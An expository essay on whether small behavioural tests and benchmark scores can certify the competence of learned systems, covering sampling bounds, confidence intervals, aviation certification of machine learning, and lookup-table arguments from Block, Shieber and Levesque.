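# Whether Small Behavioural Tests Can Certify the Competence of Complex Learned Systems

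## What a small test is asked to prove

A behavioural test of a computer system checks its answers to a set of inputs, regardless of how it reaches them. School examinations work this way, and so do benchmarks, the published collections of questions on which AI developers compare their models. Any practical test covers only a tiny fraction of the inputs the system could receive. Yet people draw broad conclusions from the results, such as that a model can do algebra or that a program is fit to advise a pilot. The problem is to determine when a small number of correct answers supports a conclusion about untested inputs.

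Certifying competence with a small test is hardest for *learned systems*, whose behaviour comes from training. A programmer decides what an ordinary program does with each kind of input and writes the decision down as instructions that a colleague can read. To train a neural network, engineers start with a very large formula full of adjustable numbers, feed it examples, measure how far each output is from the wanted one, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds they freeze the numbers. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers and researchers from the aircraft, rail and car industries, distinguishes classical software, whose behaviour is determined by instructions, from learned components, whose behaviour is determined by data. Nobody can open a trained network's file and find the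 line that handles carrying a digit in addition. Often nobody has written down the right output for every input either, because people use training largely for tasks they cannot spell out.

Software engineers distinguish between black-box and white-box testing. *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (Sritriratanarak and Garcia, 2023) describes *black-box* testing as supplying inputs and comparing the outputs with expectations, without looking at the internals. In *white-box* testing, a developer can see the internals, rerun a failed case and follow the intermediate steps to the fault. A trained network is technically a white box, because its owner can print every number in it, but those numbers explain very little. Researchers have partial methods for reading networks, but none that explains a large model as well as source code explains a program. Evaluators therefore rely mostly on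 black-box tests.

### An adding machine

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, a 2009 conference paper, Levesque imagined a room where people pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and get back the sums. A buyer might be offered a machine that does the same job. Its maker claims that it can add any twenty ten-digit numbers, and the buyer cannot look inside.

A list of twenty ten-digit numbers has two hundred digits, and each digit has ten possible values (leading zeros allowed), so there are 10^200 possible lists. A tester who checks a million of them has covered a share of 10^-194. Even a tester who had checked a billion lists a second since the Big Bang would have covered a share below 10^-173.

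An *item* is a question or task with a rule for scoring the answer. For the adding machine, an item is one list of numbers, with the rule that an answer counts only if every digit of the total is right. A *compact test* has very few items compared with the number of inputs the system could meet. By that standard, every test of the adding machine is compact, and so is every test of a language model. If a model reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10^470 possible inputs a hundred pieces long. Nearly all of those are gibberish that no user would type, which suggests that counting inputs is the wrong way to judge a test. A test should be judged by which inputs it includes and how often those inputs turn up in use.

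### One score, three claims

Suppose the machine gets a million items right. People use a score like that for three claims, and usually don't say which.

The most modest claim is about average accuracy on the kind of item in the test. If the tester wrote more lists the same way, the machine would get most of them right. A bolder claim is about *competence*, the ability to do a whole class of tasks, including those no tester ever tried. This is what the maker means by "it can add". A third claim is about *reliability*, which is measured by the system's failure rate on its *operating distribution*, the inputs it meets in use and how often each occurs.

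A machine can add random lists almost perfectly and still fail in everyday use. Suppose its builder mistakenly stored each list in a structure that keeps only one copy of each number, so the machine counts repeated numbers only once. Twenty random ten-digit numbers form 190 pairs, and each pair matches with probability one in ten billion, so about one random list in 53 million contains a repeat. A tester who draws a million random lists has only about a 2% chance of seeing one, and the machine's average accuracy on such lists is extremely high. But an accounts office that adds up the same monthly rent twelve times will get the wrong total. The machine is also not competent at adding, because it gets a recognisable kind of list wrong.

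The opposite mismatch is just as easy to construct. Suppose a machine reads only the last six digits of every number. It is right about once in 10^80 tries on random ten-digit lists, so it would score zero on any random test. In an office where no invoice reaches a million, it makes no errors, even though it still cannot do what its maker claims.

Formal definitions don't by themselves remove the ambiguity. Sritriratanarak and Garcia call a system skilled if it picks the best-ranked outputs across all possible inputs to a task, up to a threshold the user chooses. Their example is a chess program that chooses a promising move more than x per cent of the time, for any chosen x. This definition usefully combines competence and a failure rate, but it leaves open how much each position counts. The weighting matters because a chess program encounters the opening position in every game and will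 never encounter most other positions.

### What a certificate has to state

To *certify* a system here means to support a stated claim about its untested behaviour, with a stated chance of being wrong. A full certificate for the adding machine might read: "With the software it had on 1 March, this machine gives a wrong total for fewer than one list in 100,000, when all 10^200 possible lists are equally likely to be drawn. The method used to support this claim produces false claims at most 5% of the time."

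A claim of competence has four parts: the system, the range of inputs, the claimed failure rate, and the chance that the claim is wrong. A claim that omits any of these is hard to use.

The claim has to be about one specific system. If the maker retrains the machine or moves it to another chip, the tests it passed earlier were tests of a different system. For a language model, the system includes the standing instructions and tools that its operator has attached. The range of inputs has to come with frequencies, because the failure rate has no meaning without them. If the inputs change from random lists to office ledgers, the certificate for the machine that drops repeated numbers becomes worthless, even though the machine hasn't changed. The failure rate can be zero, as in "it adds *any* twenty numbers", but a claim of no failures is far stronger than a claim of few and needs a different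 sort of argument.

The part of a claim that people most often forget is the chance that its conclusion is wrong. A tester can work this out from known odds if the items were drawn at random, or from an assumption about which ways of working are possible for the machine. A tester who wrote a hundred items by hand and made no such assumption has a score but no basis for stating that chance. A bare benchmark result gives only a model's name and a percentage, and readers tend to fill in the rest in the model's favour.

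### How certifiers treat learned components

Aviation engineers have worked with something close to this for decades, and testing was only part of it. Under the conventional rules, a developer writes requirements, links the code to them, and shows by testing that the software meets each one. Engineers judge how thorough the tests were by structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. A branch that never ran points to a gap in the tests.

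Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test case gives 100% coverage of a neural network, because every neuron takes part to some degree in every computation. Judged by coverage, one test would therefore be complete. Tracing requirements to code also fails, because an individual number in a network corresponds to no identifiable requirement.

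EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, concluded in a March 2024 concept paper that existing assurance methods do not fit learning processes and that the opacity of the models makes them harder to verify than rule-based software. Where nobody can inspect a model closely enough, the agency accepts that applicants may have to address the remaining risk by separate means. High accuracy is not enough, because engineers also have to establish a model's limits, including in rare weather and with incomplete sensor data, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains.

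Regulators now ask for evidence much like the four parts of a certificate. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA focuses on the frozen model in its final configuration, and a change of hardware or software platform calls for a new analysis. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors, ties the evidence to a "declared operational domain". The agency wants measurements of performance on independent data that reflect operating conditions, plus quantified bounds on how well the results carry over to new inputs. The FAA, its American counterpart, expects requirements on a model's expected error and on a statistical level of confidence.

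Delseny and colleagues describe how the car industry can derive the size of a test from a tolerable failure rate, using automatic emergency braking as an example. Engineers use field data to estimate the probability of a rear-end collision without the device. The hazardous event must be less probable than that when the device is on board, and from this requirement they calculate how many kilometres of driving data to collect at each speed limit. Most AI benchmarks are developed in the reverse order, with the number of items coming before any tolerable failure rate.

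So far regulators have kept learned components out of the most critical roles. EASA will at first accept no learned components at the two highest of aviation's five assurance levels, where the tolerable failure rates are extremely small. The FAA has handled cases one at a time. One of the first was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, who can ignore them. Collins chose it as a trial because little could go wrong. The first edition of ED-324, a joint industry standard, will also leave out the two highest levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected it in mid-2026, but the working group in charge, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that by September 2026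 the agency was moving toward requirements for particular domains.

The two regulators disagree on a point that matters for small tests. The FAA objects that the draft standard focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on evaluating the finished model. Neither agency proposes to rely on a test score alone, but this is weaker evidence against small tests than it may seem. Regulators are holding back partly because they lack accepted methods and operating experience, and the current lack of a method doesn't show that one is impossible.

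### Why exams work on people

Outside regulated industries people settle for much less, and when the candidate is another person they are usually right to. A child who gets forty sums right has learned to add, or so most teachers would conclude. But the conclusion leans on a lot that is not in the forty sums. The teacher knows roughly how the child does it, having taught the procedure. No child has memorised the answers to all long sums. The usual slips, such as a dropped carry, are familiar, and a sensible teacher sets sums that bring them out. (A keystone set, a smallest set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding could answer correctly throughout, makes this reliance on human error explicit.)

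Someone who follows a short written procedure for adding twenty ten-digit numbers can, strictly speaking, add only lists of that size. Levesque credits them with a "general competence" anyway, as a "courtesy", because it is easy to see how the procedure extends to lists of any length. He would refuse the courtesy to someone who looked up every total in a gigantic book, since a book with a fixed number of pages can't be extended to cover longer lists. He also argues that no such book could exist.

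In both cases the judge has read the instructions. With a child, the judge has at least learned from similar children. With a trained network the judge has read nothing, and it's hard to see what would justify the same trust in a small test. Ordinary expectations can also fail, since a pupil who manages long sums will manage short ones, yet some AI systems have added longer numbers better than shorter ones. A short test of a machine may still tell us a great deal, but anyone who relies on it has to argue for the kind of assumptions a teacher can base on knowledge of children.

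Anyone making that argument about the adding machine has to address two questions. The first is whether a simple strategy, meaning any way of answering that a short program can describe, could have produced the million correct totals. The second is what those totals imply about the lists that nobody tried.

How a machine works and how often it will be right are separate questions. Levesque (2014), in *On Our Best Behaviour*, asked what we learn when "cheap tricks" achieve a good semblance of a behaviour. The natural worry is that we learn nothing about the rest of the behaviour, but a simple strategy is not necessarily a faulty one. School addition is simple and is right on every list. The program that drops repeated numbers is about as short, and it is right on all but one random list in 53 million. A tester could be certain that the machine runs some short program and still not know which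 of these it is. But a tester who drew the lists at random can infer quite a lot about further random lists without knowing how the machine works.

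## What a random sample of passed items proves

Suppose the buyer of the adding machine draws lists at random, and the machine gets every total right. Let p be its failure rate, the share of all possible lists that it gets wrong. The machine gets one random list right with probability 1 − p, and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 5%, the probability of 59 correct totals in a row would be 0.95^59, or just under 5%. So a buyer who sees 59 correct totals can conclude that either the failure rate is below 5% or the machine produced a run that had less than a one-in-twenty chance.

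The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for n. For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Passes needed for 95% confidence | Passes needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

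Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more items, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. The million correct totals from the adding machine rule out failure rates above three in a million. The program that counts repeated numbers only once would probably earn the same certificate, and the certificate would be accurate, because the program fails on random lists far less often than that.

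The 95% describes the method, not the particular machine. A machine with a failure rate of 1% or more will pass a 299-item test at most 5% of the time. If a workshop submits 1,000 machines that each fail on exactly 1% of lists, about 50 will pass and be wrongly certified as having a failure rate below 1%. To say how probable it is that a particular machine is good, a tester has to start with some assumption about machines in general. A tester who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely needs 298 passes to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. One who knows that the workshop makes bad machines needs more.

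### Why the size of the system drops out

The formula contains only p and n. It includes neither the number of possible lists, 10^200, nor anything about the machine's internals. This surprises people who think of a test as covering a share of the inputs.

Once a system stops changing, it will either pass or fail on each possible input. The chance that 299 randomly drawn inputs all pass then depends only on the proportion of possible inputs that fail, not on how many there are or how complicated the system is. (If the system's answers vary from run to run, the same argument applies to its average failure rate.) So 299 random passes support the same claim about the failure rate whether the system is a pocket calculator or a language model with a trillion parameters. But the failures may all be of one recognisable kind, and then the system lacks competence however rare they are.

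Complexity does matter when predicting performance from *training* data. Suppose a training procedure searches through H possible rules and picks one that fits all m training examples. Any single rule with a failure rate of p or more fits them all with probability at most (1 − p)^m, as before. But with H rules to choose from, the chance that at least one such rule fits by luck could be as high as H(1 − p)^m. Keeping that below 5% takes about (3 + ln H)/p examples. If the rules are all the programs 1,000 bits long, ln H is 693, and ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 70,000 examples, compared with 299 for a test. For a network with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each, the same formula gives more than a trillion. Learning theorists have much sharper bounds, but most also include some measure of the rules' complexity.

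A test doesn't need these extra passes if it uses *fresh items*, which are drawn or written after the system is final and never shown to the system or its developers before the test. It does need them when people use it to choose between systems. If a developer runs 100 versions on the same items and reports one that passed them all, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 757 passes.

### When some items fail

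A system can fail an item and still be certified. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 473 items if the test allows one failure and 628 if it allows two. The tester has to decide how many failures to allow beforehand, because anyone who extends a test until the results look good will approve too many bad systems.

When a system passes some items and fails others, testers can estimate its success rate with the exact binomial interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The interval contains every rate except those that would produce a score at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time, or a score at least as low less than 2.5% of the time.

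Hoeffding's inequality is cruder but covers more cases, including tests that give partial credit. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the observed average by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). With 95% confidence, the failure rate is therefore below the observed rate plus about 1.22/√n. For a system that fails 30 of 1,000 items, the upper limit is 6.9%. The limit is loose when failures are rare, and certifying a failure rate below 1% this way takes 14,979 items even if the system passes every one.

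These methods matter most when each item is expensive to run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates this would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved state) of the same model finished in 6 of 10.

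The observed success rate doubled from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10, but this alone is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger. The exact 95% intervals, about 7–65% for the first result and 26–88% for the second, overlap heavily. Given nine successes in twenty attempts, Fisher's exact test shows that chance alone would divide them between two groups of ten at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need more than 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, though, because it also finished a second range that the earlier one had failed to complete.

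Three successes in ten tries are informative despite the small sample, because even one success shows that the model can do the job at least sometimes. If the true rate were only 7%, the bottom of the interval, an attacker with ten independent tries would still succeed at least once about half the time. A defender would want to prepare for that even without knowing the exact rate.

A perfect score on very few items is weak evidence of reliability. AISI also has a suite of shorter cyber tasks, of which only six would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. Even if those six were drawn at random from all such tasks, passing them would rule out only failure rates above 39%, at 95% confidence.

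### Error bars on published scores

Benchmark tables usually give only a percentage. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended printing a standard error beside each score. For n right-or-wrong questions and a score s, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The interval relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a bell curve. Miller also calculated that, on plausible assumptions, an evaluator needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of three percentage points between two models.

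The formula fails for a perfect score. If s is 1, the standard error is zero, so a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets an interval from 100% to 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true accuracy and counted how often each method's interval contained it. With 100 questions, the formula's nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

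Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's 1927 score interval or a Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely. After S right answers and F wrong ones, the updated probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + F. For a score of 20 out of 20, both methods give a lower limit of about 84%. They are as easy to compute as Miller's formula and no worse on long tests, so there is little reason to use his for short ones. The exact binomial interval is also safe, though usually wider than necessary.

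*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar et al., 2025) applies Bayesian intervals to tests in which a model tries each question many times. It proposes them as a replacement for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which often gives unstable rankings. Under its rule, neither model is declared the winner while their intervals overlap, so the two Mythos Preview results would count as unresolved.

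However, their intervals estimate only the model's average success rate on the questions in the test, which is narrower than what a certificate certifies. With enough repeated tries, the interval shrinks almost to nothing even if the test has only 30 questions, but it gives no bound on how the model would do on a thirty-first. Miller separates the variation in a model's answers, which repeated tries average out, from the luck of which questions the test contains, which remains.

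### What the sample has to be like

All of this assumes that the tester drew the items from the operating distribution. If the test omits a kind of input that makes up 5% of those in use, the system may fail on all of them, and no number of passes on other kinds can guarantee a failure rate below 5%. Including kinds of input in the wrong proportions also distorts a score. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, some of which supply far more tasks than others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that picking projects with equal probability, and then tasks within them, lowered scores by three to four points relative to the full set.

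AISI's ten attempts sample Mythos Preview's behaviour on one network, so the sample size is one for judging how the model would do against company networks in general. That network is also an easy target, because it has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore cannot be sure the model could attack well-defended systems.

Most benchmarks have a similar weakness, because nobody drew their questions at random. Miller's standard errors treat the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population. This assumption is false but useful for comparing models. The imagined population consists of questions the same people might have written, so the error bars can't measure how far the benchmark's questions differ from what users ask.

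The items also have to be independent. Some benchmarks ask many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. Miller recalculated the standard errors for Anthropic models to allow for this grouping. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

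Qiu measured the same effect with GSM-Symbolic, which generates school maths problems from templates by changing the details. He gave a small maths model 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of its score across draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed the same width, but the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

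Survey statisticians calculate this loss from the number of items in each group, m, and the correlation between items in a group, ρ. The variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so 100 problems from ten templates carry about as much information as 13 independent ones. For SWE-bench projects ρ was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects carried about as much information as 26 random tasks. In the worst case, where all the items from a template pass or fail together, 300 passes from 30 templates count as 30 passes. They rule out failure rates above 9.5%, whereas a tester who ignored the templates would claim to rule out rates above 1%.

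Faulty scoring weakens the bound in a way that is easy to calculate if the errors are random. When a grader accepts half of all wrong answers, 299 recorded passes rule out only failure rates above 2%. If the grader always accepts one particular kind of wrong answer, no number of items will expose it. (Audits of published benchmarks have found plenty of scoring faults.)

Finally, the system has to stay the same between the test and the claim, and an unchanged name is weak evidence that it has. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, which a model plays through a *harness*, the software that relays each game and manages the model's memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and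 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 37 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI had already seen the effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and describes it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Yet many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Both Astra scores are sound, but they belong to different systems. The higher one is relevant to a customer who uses the adapter's settings, while someone comparing models needs the same harness for each.

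Testing different checkpoints of a model causes the same confusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that evaluators disagreed about whether Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 partly because some had tested the early version of Mythos Preview and others the stronger one.

### Why a retrained model needs its own test

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, prove that certifying a training algorithm is far harder than certifying one trained model. They distinguish a trained model's error rate from the algorithm's average error rate over all the random training sets it might receive. A few hundred held-out examples are enough to test a model, but testing an algorithm requires many times as much data as one training run uses. Developers who retrain their models often would therefore find it hard to certify the training procedure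 once and apply that certificate to every model it produces.

In their setting, the tester has N examples and wants to know how well the algorithm does when it trains on n of them. The tester can run the algorithm as often as they like, on real or invented data, but cannot analyse its code and assumes nothing about it. Suppose the test approves algorithms with an average error of τ or more at most a share α of the time. Then it approves a good algorithm, with average error R, with a probability of at most about

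α × (1 + (τ − R)/(R_max − τ))^(N/n)

where R_max is the highest error rate that any model could have on the data. The exponent N/n is the number of complete training sets that the tester's data would fill. Take a yes-or-no task with both answers equally common, and ask only whether the algorithm beats guessing. If the tester has data for one training run and one test question, and α is 5%, even a flawless algorithm wins approval only about 10% of the time.

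Luo and Barber also show that a simple test comes close to this limit. The tester splits the data into separate training sets, trains a model on each, and asks each model one fresh question. This is the zero-failure test again, with training runs in place of items, so showing that an algorithm's average error is below 1% takes 299 training runs, each on its own data set. Asking each model more questions doesn't remove the difficulty. An algorithm might produce a flawless model 99 times in 100 and otherwise produce one that gets everything wrong. Its average error is 1%, but no amount of testing on a flawless model would reveal that the algorithm sometimes fails.

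Luo and Barber prove that the same limit holds even if the algorithm is *stable*, meaning that its models change little when one example is removed from the training data. The exception is when the stability is so strong that all the models have practically the same error rate. Testing one model would then be enough, but the tester would have to know about the stability from a source other than the test.

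A retrained model therefore has no certificate, however well its predecessor did. The theorem concerns training from scratch on new random data. A light update to an existing model may well be more predictable, but showing this also requires an argument from knowledge of the training. Certifying the training recipe would mean training a frontier model 299 times, which nobody is going to do. Testing each new release on 299 fresh items takes far less compute, but it requires a continuing supply of fresh items.

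## Whether a memorised table could pass the test

Fresh items also help with an old objection to behavioural tests, that a machine could pass by storing the answers. A *lookup table* is a program that stores an answer for each input and does no computation except to find it. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence, and his main example was a table large enough to carry on a conversation.

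Block was considering Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell them apart. Block thought human judges were too easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. Its author's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore set a harder standard, which requires the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be", including questions that nobody happened to ask during the test.

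A table can meet even this standard. In an hour a judge can type only a finite number of different things. Block imagines programmers writing one sensible reply to each possible opening remark, perhaps the one his fictional Aunt Bertha would give, and then doing the same for every remark that could follow, until the end of the hour. The machine only has to find the branch that matches the conversation so far and print the reply. Drew McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013) quotes Block's verdict that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". Since nothing is wrong with its replies, Block concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces them.

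A complete table poses little risk to a buyer who wants competence rather than intelligence. If every entry is right, the machine never fails within its range, and the buyer may not care that it lacks intelligence. The danger is a partial table that holds the test items and little else.

### Too large for the universe

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepted that Block's machine is logically possible but argued that a short conversation could rule it out in practice. His argument combines random sampling with a limit on storage.

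Suppose a judge draws k prompts at random from all possible prompts, and a system replies sensibly to more than 75% of those drawn. If the system can handle no more than half of all possible prompts, the probability of such a score is below e^(−k/16). For 100 prompts, that is about 1 in 500. For 300 prompts, Shieber gives 1 in 10^10, but his formula yields about 1 in 140 million. He says that at his figure, we would expect no false positives even if all of humanity took the test. At the corrected figure, the bound would allow nearly 60 expected false positives among eight billion people.

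The slip does not weaken his argument, because the bound is very loose. The exact binomial probability of scoring at least 75% on 300 prompts with a true success rate of 50% is about 1 in 10^18. A judge who insists on a perfect score needs only 27 prompts to reduce the chance of error to 1 in 134 million.

So the judge can be confident that the system handles at least half of all possible prompts. If the system is a table, it needs an entry for each of those. English text carries about one bit of information per character, so there are roughly 2^n plausible texts of n characters. To find out how many entries could exist anywhere, Shieber allowed one bit of storage in every cube 10^−35 metres across, because trying to store a bit in a smaller space would create a black hole. The observable universe would then hold about 10^184 bits, which he rounded up to 10^200. The number of plausible prompts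 exceeds this at about 670 characters, which take less than a minute to say.

Because the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length, large errors in estimating the universe's storage capacity hardly change how long the conversation must be. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the judge would need about 4,000 characters, which is still less than five minutes of conversation. Shieber's estimate of the capacity is probably too high. Work on quantum gravity suggests that the information a region can hold is limited by its surface area, not its volume, which lowers the total to about 10^120 bits and the conversation to some 400 characters. Block had suggested that matter in some part of the universe might be infinitely divisible, so that the whole table could fit inside a head. Shieber replied that the surface limit holds however finely matter divides.

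A table also has to deliver its replies on time. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated that a machine with the whole universe for storage could sustain about 37 seconds of conversation. Allowing for the speed of light cuts the limit to about 27 seconds, because signals from distant entries would arrive too late. A memory one mile in radius, with a terabit in every cubic centimetre, would last 5.6 seconds, or about 19 words.

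None of this refutes Block's claim about what intelligence is, because that claim requires only that such a machine be logically possible. Shieber says he has answered only this argument against the Turing test. But someone testing a real machine can ignore machines that would have to be larger than the universe.

The tester must choose the prompts at random and keep them secret until the test. Shieber points out that a transcript can't prove to anyone else that this was done, because a demonstration with rehearsed questions would produce the same transcript. Someone reading a published score can't verify it either.

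### Adding by the book

Conversation is hard to use as a test case because nobody can list all the sensible replies. Levesque's Summation Room uses addition instead, where each problem has one right answer. The person in the room cannot add, but is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and uses a book to produce the sum of each list.

Book A is a table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, and so on, then copies out the total they reach. Levesque agrees that this person is not adding. But Book A needs 10^200 entries, and even on his generous estimate of 10^100 atoms in the universe, each atom would have to hold 10^100 totals. An abridged edition with 10^20 entries would be useless, since the chance of finding a random list in it is one in 10^180.

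Book B is more like a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table of the sums of single digits and instructions for using it. The person works down the rightmost column of twenty digits, keeping a running total, then writes the last digit of the total and carries the rest to the next column. Somebody who had never heard of addition could memorise these instructions. Levesque argues that this person would then know how to add, since most of us learned much the same procedure at school.

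Book C comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. The person uses it to add each number on the list to a running total, with some extra instructions for carrying. Levesque counts this as adding too. It is school addition in base ten billion, where each ten-digit number is a single "digit". So Book A differs from the others because it can't be extended to longer lists, not because of the size of its stored table.

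Levesque admits that his argument fails for smaller tasks. If people passed in only two ten-digit numbers at a time, the person could read the answer off Book C's device and would not know how to add. The device needs 10^20 entries, which in 2009 he considered the limit of what anyone could build. The sums alone would fill about 430 exabytes, or some fourteen million hard drives of 30 terabytes. Whether a tester has to take a complete table seriously therefore depends on the size of the task, and many practical tasks are much smaller than this one. A complete table for adding two three-digit numbers has a million entries and fits easily on a phone.

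For the larger task, Levesque says that a machine without a table must take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. If such a procedure works for any list, he would call it addition, however strange it looked. He compares it to a multiplication method discovered in 1962 that is much faster than the school method and quite unlike it, but is still multiplication.

This argument is persuasive about a machine that is right on every list, but no number of passed tests can show by itself that a machine is right on every list. The program that counts repeated numbers only once does not add, even though it also takes the numbers apart and combines the pieces.

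Correctly adding all 10^200 possible lists of twenty ten-digit numbers would not guarantee general competence at addition. A desk calculator with a twelve-digit display can total any of these lists, and it computes the answers rather than looking them up in a table. But it cannot display the total of 101 numbers close to ten billion, which has thirteen digits. A calculator with a wider display could, but it would be a different machine from the one that passed the test.

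### Counting passes against storage

A tester who knows how much storage a machine has can set a tighter limit on the size of a memorised table than the size of the universe does. A table must grow with every new item it answers, while a program that works out its answers can stay the same length. Enough correct answers will therefore exceed what a table could hold in the machine's storage.

Suppose a table holds n questions and n answers, all different, making m = 2n entries. It may replace each entry with a short code, but it has to be able to tell where one code stops and the next begins. By the Kraft–McMillan inequality, a result in coding theory, this is possible only if the code lengths l_i satisfy

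Σ 2^(−l_i) ≤ 1

The shortest codes that satisfy it have log₂ m bits each, so the table takes up at least m log₂ m bits. (An entry that occurs n_i times can have a shorter code, of log₂(m/n_i) bits.) The program that looks up and decodes the entries needs more space, so the true minimum is higher.

For a program one million bits long, m log₂ m reaches the program's length when m is about 62,700. Once the program has correctly answered about 31,400 different questions with different answers, it can't be a table of this kind. A table of the adding machine's million correct totals would take at least 42 million bits, or about five megabytes. A buyer who knew that the machine had only one megabyte of storage could rule out the table, but not if the machine had as much storage as an ordinary phone.

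Large language models have room for far larger tables. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each occupies 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so a tester would need about 2 × 10^11 correct answers to rule out a memorised table by counting. That is more than twenty million times the 9,622 DROP questions in Miller's analysis.

Even this figure is too low for some kinds of memorisation, because the formula assumes that the table keeps a distinguishable record of each question. A program could instead use each question to compute an address and store only the answer there. On an exam with four options per question, each answer takes about two bits, so the same model would have room for about eight trillion answers. It would respond at random to questions whose answers it had not stored, but a tester who asked none of those questions would not discover this.

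A test that uses fresh items does not need more items than the model can store. If the trillion-parameter model used all its capacity to store a table of 2 × 10^11 lists for the Summation Room, the chance that a random list was in the table would be 2 in 10^189, so in practice the model could only guess. Its best guess would be a total near 100 billion, the middle of the range, and any single total there is correct for about one in 32 billion lists. One correct answer to a fresh list is therefore strong evidence against a table, while billions of correct answers to lists that the model could have stored are not.

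A few more items are necessary when guessing is easier. A model that guesses among four options has a one-in-four chance on each question, and needs luck on five fresh questions in a row before the probability falls below one in 1,000. The questions must also come from a space much larger than the model's storage. A new quiz on the capitals of the world can't exclude memorisation, because there are only about 200 of them. (Nor should it, since memorising them is how anyone learns capitals.)

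Whether published benchmarks supply fresh items, given how often their questions leak into training data, is another matter.

### The programs in between

McDermott thinks philosophers dismissed the table too quickly. He lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly from a vocabulary of 10,000 common words, and estimates that there are about 3.3 × 10^367 possible inputs per turn. A table covering fifty exchanges would need about 10^18,376 entries. (He prints 10^17,500, but 367 × 50 is already 18,350.) Programmers couldn't write that many replies. McDermott argues that if an impossibly large troupe of actors recorded them instead, the judge would really be talking to the actors after a delay.

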